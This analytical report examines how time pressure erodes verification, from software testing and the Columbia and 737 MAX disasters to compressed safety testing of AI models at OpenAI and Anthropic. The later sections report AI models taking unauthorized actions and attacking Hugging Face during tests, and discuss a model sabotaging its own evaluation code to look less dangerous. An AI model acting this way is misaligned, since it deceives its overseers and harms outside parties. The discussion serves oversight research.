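Building ran 30% over, but testing lost 75% of its time. If the product has 100 faults, customers now get about 61 of them instead of 14, even though the testers were as careful as ever and nobody panicked or misread a result. A manager who gives up the weeks one at a time may also not notice the growing harm, since losing the first week lets far fewer extra faults through than losing the third. The person who approves the release sees a list of 39 faults instead of 86, so less testing can make the product look better.

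*Time Pressure in Software Engineering* (Kuutila, Mäntylä and colleagues, 2019), a review of 102 papers, describes how all earlier delays affect testers. Hurried programmers may also hand over worse software, which needs more testing when there is less time for it.

### Shortcuts that nobody reports

Workers can also cut quality without telling their manager. INFORMS's *Turn Up the Schedule Pressure, Improve the Quality, Says O.R. Study* (2001) describes a team that was late with software for a new factory. The developers took a shortcut that they knew would eventually crash the system, but only once their part in it was less obvious. They met their deadline, but the factory shut down a few months later, which cost more than installing the software late would have.

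Austin (2001), in *The Effects of Time Pressure on Quality in Software Development*, used game theory to work out when developers who care about quality will take shortcuts. In his model, two developers report to a manager who cannot see shortcuts. Each has a probability p of getting a deadline she can't meet without one, and doesn't know whether her colleague has such a deadline too. A developer with such a deadline can do the work properly and report that she is late, or take a shortcut and appear to be on time.

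Being late damages her career only if her colleague seems to be on time. A shortcut harms both of them, because bad software gives the company a bad name. Suppose looking worse than her colleague costs her 4 points and one shortcut costs each of them 2. If her colleague is always honest, the colleague will be on time with probability 1 − p, so

expected cost of reporting late = 4 × (1 − p)

cost of a shortcut = 2

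An engineer takes the shortcut when 20% of deadlines are impossible, because the expected penalty for honesty is 3.2. The penalty falls to only 0.4 when 90% are impossible, since her colleague is probably late as well. She switches to honesty when half the deadlines are impossible or, in general, when the impossible share equals 1 minus the ratio of the quality penalty to the career penalty.

Austin found that tighter deadlines lead to more shortcuts up to the threshold, because developers take one whenever a deadline is impossible. Above the threshold, they stop taking shortcuts altogether. Adding slack to a schedule makes impossible deadlines rarer, but it can make developers more ashamed of missing the ones that remain. According to INFORMS, Austin therefore advised managers to plan with generous estimates but give developers deadlines that few of them regularly meet.

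The advice depends on how colleagues already behave. If a colleague always takes shortcuts, she always seems to be on time, and an honest developer looks bad whenever she is late. Cheating is then the better choice for both of them at any value of p. Austin assumes that developers will cooperate on being honest if that could leave them all better off, but in a team where everyone cuts corners, nobody gains by being the first to stop. The model also applies only where missed deadlines are ordinary, which can be true of deadlines inside a company but is less likely for a launch date promised to customers.

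*Impact of time pressure on software quality* (Basten, Müller and colleagues, 2021) reports the first experimental tests. In one, 48 students chose between abstract options described as software decisions. In the other, 124 students did small web programming tasks. The last column of the table is calculated from the published counts.

| Experiment | Impossible deadlines | Honest when the deadline was impossible | Shortcuts as a share of all tasks |
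|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract choices | 40% | 25% | 30% |
| | 60% | 58% | 25% |
| | 75% | 56% | 33% |
| | 90% | 79% | 19% |
| Programming | 40% | 43% | 26% |
| | 50% | 55% | 24% |
| | 70% | 63% | 27% |
| | 90% | 60% | 36% |

The students were more honest when impossible deadlines were common, as Austin predicted, but there was no sudden switch at 50%. Basten and colleagues conclude that time pressure can help quality. That is fair for the abstract choices, where students facing 90% impossible deadlines were almost always honest by the second half, but doubtful for the programming tasks. Customers care about the number of shortcuts in the product, and shortcuts rose from 26% to 36% of tasks because impossible deadlines increased faster than honesty did. The trend in the programming experiment was also not significant when Basten and colleagues compared pairs of students instead of treating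 each choice separately (p = 0.173). These results give some support to Austin's idea about stigma but much less to his advice on deadlines.

### Shortcuts that create more work

A shortcut can make the next deadline harder to meet. *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001) explains how this happens, drawing on more than a dozen case studies of companies in industries from cars to semiconductors.

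A manager whose team falls short of its target can ask people to work longer or improve the way they work. Improvement takes months or years to pay off, so she asks for more hours. When people have no more hours to give, they skip maintenance, documentation and training. Output rises at once, because machines that miss a service keep running for a while. Later the machines break down, the team falls further behind, and people skip more of this work. Repenning and Sterman call this the capability trap.

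Whether skipped checks lead to more and more skipping depends on how much repair work they cause later. Suppose a team skips ten hours of checking, and each skipped hour causes two hours of repairs during the next project. The team starts that project 20 hours behind. If it makes up the time by skipping 20 hours of checks, it starts the following project 40 hours behind, and the one after that 80 hours behind. If each skipped hour causes only half an hour of repairs, the time to make up shrinks from ten hours to five and then to two and a half. Both repair rates are invented, and few companies would know their own.

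Managers may also misread the effect of pressure. In Repenning and Sterman's example, a manager needs six more hours of work a week from each employee, so she applies pressure. People find two hours by cutting breaks and other idle time, and take the other four from training and improvement. The manager sees six extra hours and concludes that her staff had been slacking for all six, when the real slack was two. When output falls months later, she applies more pressure.

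Employees make this worse by hiding what they skipped. Engineers at one company called their weekly progress meeting the "liars' club" because everyone hid known defects, hoping someone else would have to admit to a delay first. The company then found the defects late, when they were expensive to repair. This resembles Austin's model, in which a colleague always seems to be on time.

The case studies are strong evidence that such a cycle can happen, because both engineers and managers described it, but weaker evidence of how often it does. Repenning and Sterman built their model from companies that were struggling to improve. They would have had little reason to study a company that skipped some paperwork, shipped on time and suffered no harm. People under pressure also don't always hide bad news. In an experiment that Kuutila and colleagues describe, time pressure made people more willing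 to report it.

### What happened in software projects

Nan and Harter (2009), in *Impact of Budget and Schedule Pressure on Software Development Cycle Time*, looked for these effects in project records from a large international technology firm. They measured pressure by how far the customer had pushed the budget or schedule below what the project team thought realistic.

*Hva skjer når budsjett eller leveransedato presses?*, a summary of the study by the Norwegian research institute Simula, reports that the 66 projects took less time and work as budget cuts rose to about 10%. Cuts of between 10% and 25% brought no further gain, and cuts above 25% made projects take more time and work. So a team that thinks it needs €1 million might do slightly better with €900,000 and worse with €700,000.

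The result for delivery dates is less clear. Nan and Harter found no significant curve, so no point at which moderate schedule pressure stopped helping and started to hurt. Simula reports no measurable effect, while Kuutila and colleagues read the same study as showing a linear effect, with tighter dates making projects faster. These readings can't both be right, but neither supports the idea that a moderate amount of deadline pressure works best.

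*The Impact of Schedule Pressure on Software Development* (Nan, Harter and Thomas, 2003) found that projects finished soonest when managers cut the team's estimated time by 55%, and took the least work when they cut it by 74%. It is hard to believe that a team asking for ten weeks would generally do the least work if given about two and a half. The study used a small sample, whose size it did not give, and data from 1984 to 1994. Perhaps the teams padded their estimates, or a few unusual projects skewed the results.

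Finishing sooner is worth little if the product is worse, so efficiency and quality have to be considered together. In the company records and experiments that Kuutila and colleagues compared, seven papers found that time pressure made development more efficient, two found that it helped up to a point, and two found that it made development less efficient. For quality, nine found harm and three found improvement, though two of those three results were indistinguishable from no effect. Counting papers this way gives a small classroom experiment the same weight as a study of hundreds of projects, and journals may have rejected studies that found no effect.

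Kuutila and colleagues suspect that quality falls simply because people have or use less time. An experiment by Mäntylä and Itkonen, in which students tested software by hand, fits this. Hurried testers found fewer defects each but more per hour. Several hurried testers together could find 71% more defects than unhurried ones for the same total effort, though they also reported many duplicates. Each hurried tester found less because they stopped before the slow part of the search, as in the example with one week of testing, and not because their judgment had failed.

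Time pressure harms some kinds of work more than others. Developers at one telecoms company blamed it for 40% of defects overall, but for 70% of those in which the program's method was wrong or inefficient and only 17% of those in which a feature was missing or wrong. A missing feature is easy to spot with a checklist, while noticing a bad method may take longer thought. People like to blame deadlines for their mistakes, so the gap between 70% and 17% is more informative than either figure.

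Code review is an obvious step to skip. In a survey of 226 people at software companies, 75% cited time pressure as an obstacle to reviewing code. Most simulation models in the literature review by Kuutila and colleagues assume that a compressed schedule increases total work, because faults come back as repairs. The models appear to contradict the projects that finished with less work, but Kuutila and colleagues point out that the gains may come early and the harms late, and Repenning and Sterman would agree. However, a study that ends at delivery cannot test this explanation.

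### Columbia and the date on the screensaver

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing all seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank during launch and damaged the left wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which published its report that August, examined both the foam and how NASA's managers had dealt with it.

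NASA had committed to launching a section of the International Space Station on 19 February 2004, which meant flying ten shuttle missions in less than 16 months. Headquarters gave employees a screensaver that counted down to the date. Columbia was on a science mission and did not visit the station, but a delay to the shuttle fleet would have threatened the schedule. In October 2002, foam had struck a booster rocket on another flight. Managers approved the next two launches, the second of which was Columbia's, before engineers had resolved the problem.

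Engineers saw the new strike on film the day after launch. They made three requests for pictures of the wing from military satellites or telescopes, but got none. Managers wanted proof that the pictures were necessary, and the engineers could hardly provide it without seeing the damage. The Board noted that engineers had to prove the shuttle was unsafe, a reversal of the usual burden of proof.

During Columbia's 16 days in orbit, mission managers met five times, although the rules required daily meetings. Their chair told one meeting that there was not much anyone could do about damage during the flight. In Janis and Mann's terms, she seems to have lost hope of a remedy rather than panicked over a lack of time. The Board later concluded that a rescue by another shuttle would have been difficult but feasible if NASA had discovered the damage early.

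Some evidence suggests that managers weighed verification against the schedule. The chair was also due to help manage the next launch, and had asked about the reasons for accepting earlier foam strikes. If those reasons were bad, NASA would have to delay that launch, and perhaps the station too. But the managers' stated objections to the pictures were about procedure and the lack of a remedy, and the Board wrote only that the date "may well have influenced" how they handled the foam.

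Habit explains more than the deadline does about why NASA managers did not check Columbia for damage after foam struck it. Foam had come off on more than 80% of the 79 shuttle flights for which NASA had usable pictures, and those shuttles had returned safely, so managers saw foam damage as something to repair between flights. The deadline on NASA's countdown screensaver cannot have created that belief, because most of those flights took place years before anyone chose the date, but it gave managers a reason not to reopen the question.

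The loss of Challenger in 1986 has a similar history. The evening before the launch, engineers at the company that made the booster rockets warned that cold weather could stop rubber seals from working. NASA managers challenged them, and the company's managers withdrew the warning. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that the pressure of that evening explains less than the years before it, when engineers and managers had repeatedly found damaged seals, studied them and judged the risk acceptable. She called this the normalization of deviance. She argued that budgets and schedules mattered mainly because they shaped what people at NASA came to accept. Vaughan also worked on the Columbia report, so its similar conclusions are not independent support for hers.

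### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both, a system called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high. The US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure published its final report on the crashes in September 2020. The committee's Democratic majority staff wrote the report and made a case against Boeing and the regulator, but they supported that case with many internal documents.

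Boeing was competing with the Airbus A320neo, which was already winning orders. Boeing's decision to update the 737, a 1960s design, looks like the familiar response that threat rigidity predicts, although it was also cheaper and quicker than developing a new aircraft. Boeing wanted pilots of older 737s to fly the MAX without simulator training, and had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if its pilots needed that training.

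The committee found that Boeing had cut planned verification work to save money, including 2,000 hours of repeat tests on the aircraft's electronics, 3,000 hours of support for test flights and 8,000 hours of work on a cockpit simulator. It also found that there had been warnings about MCAS. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and judged the result catastrophic, but Boeing continued to assume that pilots would react within about four seconds. In 2015 a Boeing engineer asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor.

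Narrowed attention is a poor explanation for what happened at Boeing, because people there asked the right questions years before the crashes and had time to answer them. A deliberate trade-off explains the training target and the cuts in testing much better, though the documents don't show that anyone knowingly accepted a serious chance of a crash. Decision-makers may have believed that pilots would cope.

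The structure of certification mattered too, because the Federal Aviation Administration relied on Boeing employees to do much of its checking. In a 2016 Boeing survey of these employees, 39% of respondents reported undue pressure. An engineer in that position has to consider her employer's launch plans while she decides whether its aircraft meets the rules.

The MAX doesn't fit the example of the squeezed testing week. Boeing delivered the first one in May 2017, several months earlier than originally planned, so verification did not shrink because building had run late. It is also unclear whether the lost hours would have prevented the crashes. The simulator test in 2012 had already revealed the danger, and a test helps only if the people who receive the result act on it.

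### Investigators mostly see failures

Accident investigators are very good at finding out who knew what and when, but they are much less able to show how dangerous a tight schedule is, because they rarely examine projects that hurried and had no accident.

Studying only failed projects can make schedule pressure look like a cause when it isn't. Suppose 700 of 1,000 projects have a tight schedule and 300 do not, and that 2% of each group fail. Investigators who study the 20 failures will find schedule pressure in 14 of them, although it made no difference. Surveys of failed projects have the same problem. Kuutila and colleagues cite one in which the delivery date had affected the development process in 93% of failed software projects. But they also cite an estimate that 60% to 80% of all software projects run late, so date trouble must be common among successful projects too.

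Studies of FDA deadlines at least compare drugs that caused trouble with drugs that didn't. The closest equivalent for the shuttle would be to read the meeting minutes from the many flights that lost foam and landed safely. If managers on those flights also turned down requests for pictures, the refusals would be much better evidence of how NASA worked than of the February deadline's effect.

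## What is on record about compressed AI model releases

After the shuttle and 737 MAX disasters, official investigators published internal records from NASA and Boeing. Outsiders know much less about how companies decide to release AI models. Most of what they know comes from the developers, former employees and journalists with confidential sources. Nearly all of it concerns the American companies OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude.

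Before a release, a developer tests whether the new model can do dangerous things, such as help someone build a weapon, and how it behaves when it works on its own. The developer usually publishes the results in a safety report called a system card. A compressed schedule gives the people who run or interpret these tests less time than usual. A fast release doesn't necessarily have a compressed schedule, because the developer may have started testing early or automated much of the work.

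| Date | Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | OpenAI tested GPT-4o for catastrophic risks in about a week | Anonymous report |
| April 2025 | OpenAI gave some testers days instead of months | Anonymous report |
| February 2026 | Anthropic's staff worked under time pressure when testing Claude Opus 4.6 | Developer's own statement |
| September 2026 | OpenAI executives answered concerns about monitoring by pointing to a release date | Messages that reporters saw, and anonymous staff |
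| October 2026 | OpenAI hurries from launch to launch without enough care | Named testimony |
| November 2026 | Staff at both companies fear that executives will put profits before safety | Anonymous report |

### From six months to a few days

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. Two months later, The Washington Post reported, citing three anonymous people, that safety staff had felt pressure to rush tests for catastrophic risks because the company's leaders had already set a launch date. OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the tests began.

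A member of the testing team, also anonymous, told the newspaper that the tests had taken a single week. This person thought a week was enough, but conceded that the schedule had been squeezed and that the company was rethinking its approach. A spokesperson said OpenAI had not cut corners, although the launch had been stressful for its teams.

The two sides roughly agree about the one-week testing period but disagree about whether it made the tests worse. The party invitations suggest that OpenAI's leaders expected the model to pass, but they don't show that the company would have released it if it had failed.

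Jan Leike, OpenAI's head of alignment (the work of making AI systems do what people intend), resigned in the week of the GPT-4o launch. Goldman and Kahn (2024) reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* that he accused the company of putting "shiny products" before safety. His testimony deserves some weight because he gave his name and had led one of the main safety teams, but he was describing the company's priorities over several years, not the tests on GPT-4o.

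In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing eight anonymous people familiar with the testing, reported that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside testers only days to examine its newest models. Some testers had less than a week for the o3 model, whereas testers of GPT-4, released in 2023, had six months. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them. Johannes Heidecke, then its head of safety systems, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

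OpenAI's reply is reasonable for tests with fixed questions. If a test has 1,000 questions and a person needs ten minutes to mark each answer, marking them all takes about 167 hours, or a month of full-time work. A program that marks one answer a second finishes in 17 minutes, and if it marks as well as the person, the company loses nothing by using it.

Automation helps less in finding abilities that nobody has thought to test for. A GPT-4 tester told the Financial Times that testers found some of the model's dangerous abilities only two months into testing. If so, a week of the same work would have missed them. But GPT-4's testers were probably also working out how to test such a model, and later testers could build on what they had learned.

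### Anthropic's own statement about time pressure

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 has a short section called "On evaluation integrity under time pressure." In it, Anthropic writes that its staff, under time pressure, used the model extensively to debug the software that tested it, analyse the results and fix problems. They used the model through Claude Code, a tool that lets it write and change computer programs.

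Anthropic points out that a model with harmful goals could interfere with the software that tests its abilities. Suppose 30 of the 200 hacking tasks in a test crash because of a fault in the testing software. The software counts each crash as a failure, so a model that solves 120 of the other 170 tasks scores 60%, although it solved about 71% of the tasks that worked. An engineer asks the model to fix the fault and receives several hundred lines of new code an hour before the results are due. If the new code also marks some correct answers as wrong, whether through sabotage or an ordinary programming mistake, she may not notice, and the model will look less dangerous than it is.

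Anthropic didn't think this was a significant risk with Opus 4.6. It thought models trained by its current methods were unlikely to have coherent, dangerous goals, and had found no evidence of such goals in this one. The lack of evidence is a weaker reason than it seems, because some of the tests may have run on software the model had helped repair. But outside organizations, including the UK AI Security Institute, also tested Opus 4.6, so the case doesn't depend only on Anthropic's software.

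Anthropic was more worried about the future, warning that as models improve and "development timelines remain compressed", teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand. That would amount to skipping code review, a shortcut that many software developers blame on time pressure. Anthropic said it was monitoring the risk and developing ways to reduce it.

A company has little reason to invent an admission like this, so it is good evidence that the people testing Opus 4.6 were short of time. It does not show that Anthropic cut any tests. Anthropic called its safety evaluation of the model the most comprehensive it had attempted, which is consistent with a shortage of time, because if a company doubles the number of tests but keeps the same staff and deadline, each test gets half as much attention.

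The interval between finishing a model and releasing it can also understate how long the testers had. Anthropic tested several versions of Opus 4.6 during training and used the best score any version achieved to assess the model's dangerous abilities. OpenAI has also tested earlier versions. A former employee told the Financial Times that this was bad practice if the released model was different, and OpenAI answered that the versions were basically identical. Early testing gives testers more time, but they still need some at the end to check that the final version behaves like the ones they tested.

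More time with the existing tests would have done little to answer some questions about Opus 4.6. The model scored close to 100% on one set of cybersecurity tasks, and Anthropic concluded that it could no longer use its current tests to track progress in that field. To judge whether the model could do the whole job of a junior researcher, Anthropic relied mainly on impressions and a survey of 16 employees. None of them thought it could do the job with the tools available then or in the near future, though some thought it might with much better ones. Anthropic would need harder tests to answer these questions better, and those take time to develop.

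### The answer that worried employees received

The New York Times reported in September 2026, in an article that DT Next reprinted, that two OpenAI employees had written to top executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. According to the report, the executives answered that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the company could release the models on time. Months later, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test.

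Reporters saw messages in which the employees described their worries. The claim that OpenAI then added no safeguards rests on the word of the employees, who spoke anonymously. Drew Pusateri, a spokesperson for OpenAI, said the company took all security concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting them. He also said it recognized "a need to move faster" in improving its security. His reply disputes that executives ignored their staff, but not what they reportedly said about the release date. (The New York Times is suing OpenAI over copyright, as it told its readers.)

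OpenAI has confirmed part of what the employees said. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, a statement of 18 August 2026, it acknowledged that it had not monitored every test and training run in which models used tools. It had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest. But OpenAI may have left this gap partly because it misjudged which work was dangerous. Hurry and misjudgment can also combine, since a company without time to monitor everything has to guess what matters most.

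Monitoring can cause delays that a manager with a deadline would notice. OpenAI estimates that its new system needs about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors, although the figure varies a lot. If tests would keep all the available machines busy for ten days, monitoring them on the same machines would add about two days. OpenAI would also have had to build the system before the attack, and it has not said how long that would have delayed a release.

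In this case, the shortcut was in the safeguards around the tests, not in how long the tests ran. Testing a powerful model can itself do harm, so a longer test with the same poor monitoring would have been no safer.

### A resignation and a set of fears

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI in October 2026 and explained why in an essay for The Atlantic. According to The Indian Express, he had worked there for three and a half years, helped draft its framework for managing severe risks, and overseen the safety reports for 12 launches of its most advanced models. He wrote that as the company "sprints from one launch to the next", it was failing to take the care he thought necessary.

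Robinson was better placed to judge than most critics, because he could compare 12 launches as an insider. But he judged OpenAI by his own standard, that advanced AI needs safeguards more like those in nuclear power and aviation. Someone who thinks today's models need less care could accept his description of how OpenAI works and still disagree with his conclusion.

Robinson blamed OpenAI's culture at least as much as its launch dates. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes his view that the company's approach to safety begins with "unimpeded optimism" about solving problems as they arise. OpenAI releases systems and strengthens their safeguards when problems appear, a practice it calls iterative deployment. A defender of this practice could say that real use exposes faults no test would find. Robinson's explanation resembles Vaughan's account of Challenger, in which schedules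 mattered mainly because they shaped what people came to accept. If Robinson is right, postponing a single launch would change little.

OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down.

A month later, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen anonymous sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. The sources said many employees no longer believed the most powerful internal models could be released safely. Some insiders thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Employees and researchers also feared that executives would choose profits over safety.

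That is a fear about future decisions, not a report that a company shortened its tests. The models were also still unreleased, which suggests caution at least as much as haste. An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back even when this was costly. It added that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. The attack on Hugging Face, which involved unreleased models, supports this.

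Readers cannot check how much an anonymous employee saw or whether that employee has a grievance. But employees who talk to reporters risk their jobs. Mint reports that OpenAI recently dismissed three researchers for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Whatever those three did, their dismissal gives other employees a reason to stay anonymous.

### When developers slowed down

OpenAI and Anthropic also slowed their work several times in 2026, though not always by choice. In June the US government asked OpenAI to stagger the release of its model GPT-5.6, customer by customer, because of security concerns (Stan, 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*).

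The next slowdown followed the attack on Hugging Face. In its August statement, OpenAI said it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. OpenAI said it had also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold and suspended other research until it could secure that work. It said that meeting the new security standards had meant "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no figures.

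Anthropic also paused some of its training after its models took unauthorized actions during tests. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), the company moved about 150 product engineers to its security, reliability and privacy teams, while product teams stopped developing new features. Each reassigned team could return to its old work once it met security criteria, rather than on a set date. Safety experts who spoke to Fortune (2026) welcomed the two companies' pauses and new controls, but some thought more was needed.

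In late September OpenAI announced another pause in training its most advanced models. Days later it said it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of security concerns raised by its own researchers. This is the strongest evidence that a company will sometimes put such concerns ahead of a release date. Months earlier, by the employees' account, OpenAI executives had responded to a similar warning by citing the schedule. By September the company had been through a very public attack, so its decision may reflect the attack more than how it normally handles warnings.

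OpenAI later said that suspending the training and testing of its most capable models had put it at a competitive disadvantage. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the company described having to decide on the pause without knowing whether other developers applied comparable standards. In a race, that uncertainty and the risk of rivals catching up can put pressure on a developer that would rather wait.

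On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced further delays. Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says* reports that the company had put off the start of pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model from November to January, and would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress on security. Anthropic had also postponed the full internal use of one advanced model and paused the general release of new ones. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay in pretraining. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) also reported the delay, but both outlets relied on Amodei's announcement, so they don't independently confirm his reasons.

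Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using any new advanced model to help build its successors. Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days. He said that Anthropic might lengthen the wait later, and that even a short wait would keep the company from immediately using a new model to work on the next generation.

These companies may also benefit from being seen to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) warns that commercial incentives can start a "race to the bottom" and says that Anthropic has tried to make companies compete on safety instead. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) adds that many recruits chose Anthropic because of its responsible practices, and that the company has repeatedly given up revenue or some of its lead for its mission. If caution attracts staff, a company has a reason to announce every delay and not disclose any test it shortened.

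In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) is more sceptical of Anthropic's record. He thinks the company sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage and sometimes doesn't, and that at other times circumstances force its decision in ways outsiders can't easily see.

A pause in training does not necessarily give testers more time. If the company keeps its release date, the pause shortens the final tests, as late building work does in other engineering projects. None of the reports describes this happening at OpenAI or Anthropic. To protect the final tests, a company also has to move the release date, or give it up, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra.

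### How common is compression, and what does it cost?

These cases don't show how often developers compress their tests, because employees have a reason to contact a reporter when they think a launch was reckless and little reason when it went smoothly. Suppose reporters have learned of three rushed launches at a company that has made 12. The share of launches that were rushed is 25% if employees tell reporters about every rushed launch, but 100% if they tell reporters about only one in four. The reports also contain almost nothing about schedules at Google, Meta or Chinese developers, whose testers may have more time or may be less willing to talk.

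It is even harder to say what longer tests would have found. The best evidence is the tester's recollection that some of GPT-4's dangerous abilities appeared only after two months, but it comes from one anonymous person and concerns a much older model. The case of GPT-6.1 Astra is evidence to the contrary, since OpenAI's researchers raised their concerns in time to stop its release.

Amodei says that the delay in pretraining helped Anthropic find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. These were not dangerous abilities in a model, and Global News does not report how serious they were. Anthropic also assigned more people to the search, so the extra time was not the only reason it found so many.

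A developer could find out what a short schedule made it miss by continuing its tests after a release for as long as its testers had originally wanted. It could then publish any late findings that would have changed its decision. Outside assessors could compare planned and actual schedules if they had access to both. OpenAI began admitting such assessors in November 2026, but Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes a safety researcher who says that none of them can read the company's internal Slack messages.

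## Which effects of pressure plausibly arise in AI release decisions

Outsiders can't watch executives approve an AI model, but developers publish rules for who tests it and who decides whether to release it. These rules show where a shortage of time could do damage and which of the effects found in laboratories and other industries could occur there.

### Who decides, and how long they take

A release decision has six steps. Staff choose tests, run them, work out what odd results mean, and compare the results with thresholds the company set beforehand. Senior people then approve the model or hold it back, and after a release other staff respond to any problems.

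OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages in a model's life. Staff first train and test it inside a sandbox, a sealed-off computer system. Employees then use it for practical work, and finally customers get it. A model needs a safety review to advance to the next stage, so at least one decision comes before the decision to launch publicly.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group consists of senior safety staff from across the company. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says the group can recommend approval, further tests or stronger protections. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leaders can accept or reject this advice, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees them. But in November 2026 OpenAI wrote only that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group. This wording does not specify which models the group must examine,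 or whether it examines them before the decision.

When Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it gave one team the job of finding fault. Three other teams tested the model and reported on it, and the Alignment Stress Testing team then independently criticized their report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, decided which safeguards the model needed.

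| Step | OpenAI | Anthropic, February 2026 | Known time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing tests | Staff, with outside advice | Bio, Cyber and Takeoff Intel teams | Not published |
| Running tests | Staff and outside testers | The same teams and outside testers | Days to months |
| Interpreting odd results | Staff and outside experts | The same teams, then Alignment Stress Testing | Not published |
| Comparing with thresholds | Staff and the Safety Advisory Group | Responsible Scaling Officer and chief executive, using the teams' report | Weeks in one case |
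| Approval | Company leaders, overseen by the board's committee | Responsible Scaling Officer and chief executive | Not published |
| Response after release | Incident response teams | Staff who monitor misuse | Minutes to days |

OpenAI took weeks to assess its model Astra. Early in August 2026, the company said that Astra might have reached its "Critical" level for hacking, at which a model can find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that the company ran more tests and concluded on 1 September that Astra had reached that level. The thresholds are also changing. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August that the company was rewriting its framework, much of which dates from 2023.

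Governments can also take part in the approval step, as the US government did with OpenAI's GPT-5.6. McNeal (2026) reports in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* that this followed an executive order asking some AI companies to voluntarily submit new models for review.

### Grading the effects

Each effect of pressure occurs only under certain conditions, and AI release decisions meet some of these conditions better than others. In the table, an effect is "well supported" if there is good evidence that it occurs in other settings and that AI releases meet its conditions. It is "plausible" if the evidence on one of these points is incomplete, and "weakly supported" if the evidence for the effect is poor or releases seldom meet its conditions.

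| Effect | What it needs | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Reduced verification | A fixed date and unfinished tests | Well supported |
| Early closure on a reassuring reading | Ambiguous results, little time and a preferred answer | Plausible |
| Reliance on a few headline measures | More results than approvers have time to study | Plausible |
| Defensive avoidance | A belief that waiting cannot help | Weakly supported |
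| Hypervigilance | A belief that time is about to run out | Weakly supported for launches, plausible for emergencies |
| Effects of acute cortisol | A decision soon after a shock | Weakly supported |
| Threat rigidity | A threat to vital interests and a practised routine | Weakly supported |

Time pressure can reduce verification even when nobody is stressed. If the release date is fixed and the tests are unfinished, some testing has to be left out. Patent examiners searched less when they had less time, and people who tested OpenAI's models have described getting days when earlier testers had months. Running tests and interpreting odd results are the steps most likely to be cut short, because they come late and have no set end point.

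The grade concerns whether developers do less checking, not how much harm results. A company can protect some of its tests by automating them or by starting them during training, as both companies do. Time pressure may weaken outside checks more. Anthropic had promised a report on the risk of sabotage for every model more capable than Opus 4.5. It prepared one for Opus 4.6 but planned to publish it shortly after the launch, too late for outside critics to influence the release. Anthropic did not give a reason for the timing, so the schedule may or may not explain it.

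### When the results are ambiguous

People who want an answer quickly tend to seize on early evidence and then stop looking. They can do this only if the evidence allows more than one reading, as it often does for advanced models. The employees Anthropic surveyed did not think that Opus 4.6 could do a junior researcher's whole job with current tools. But the model's test scores had roughly reached the level below which the company could easily rule this out, and on one test an experimental set of supporting tools more than doubled its performance.

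The biology results were also mixed. Opus 4.6 did better than its predecessor on a range of biology tasks, but was slightly less helpful to people in a trial with experts. Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for biological and similar weapons, but conceded that this was less clear than it would have liked. Someone could have found reasonable support in these results for either launching the model or delaying it, depending on which they hoped to do.

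A wish for any definite answer does not explain why people would choose the reassuring one, because they could end the uncertainty just as quickly by assuming the worst. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* states that the company has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule this out. Settling the question early favours a launch only if people also prefer the reassuring answer, and a launch date gives them a reason to prefer it.

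Early closure does the most damage when the first evidence is weak. Say reviewers think there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerous. They use a test that safe models pass 95% of the time and dangerous ones pass 60% of the time. If the model passes, the chance that it is dangerous is

(0.2 × 0.6) ÷ (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.95) ≈ 0.136

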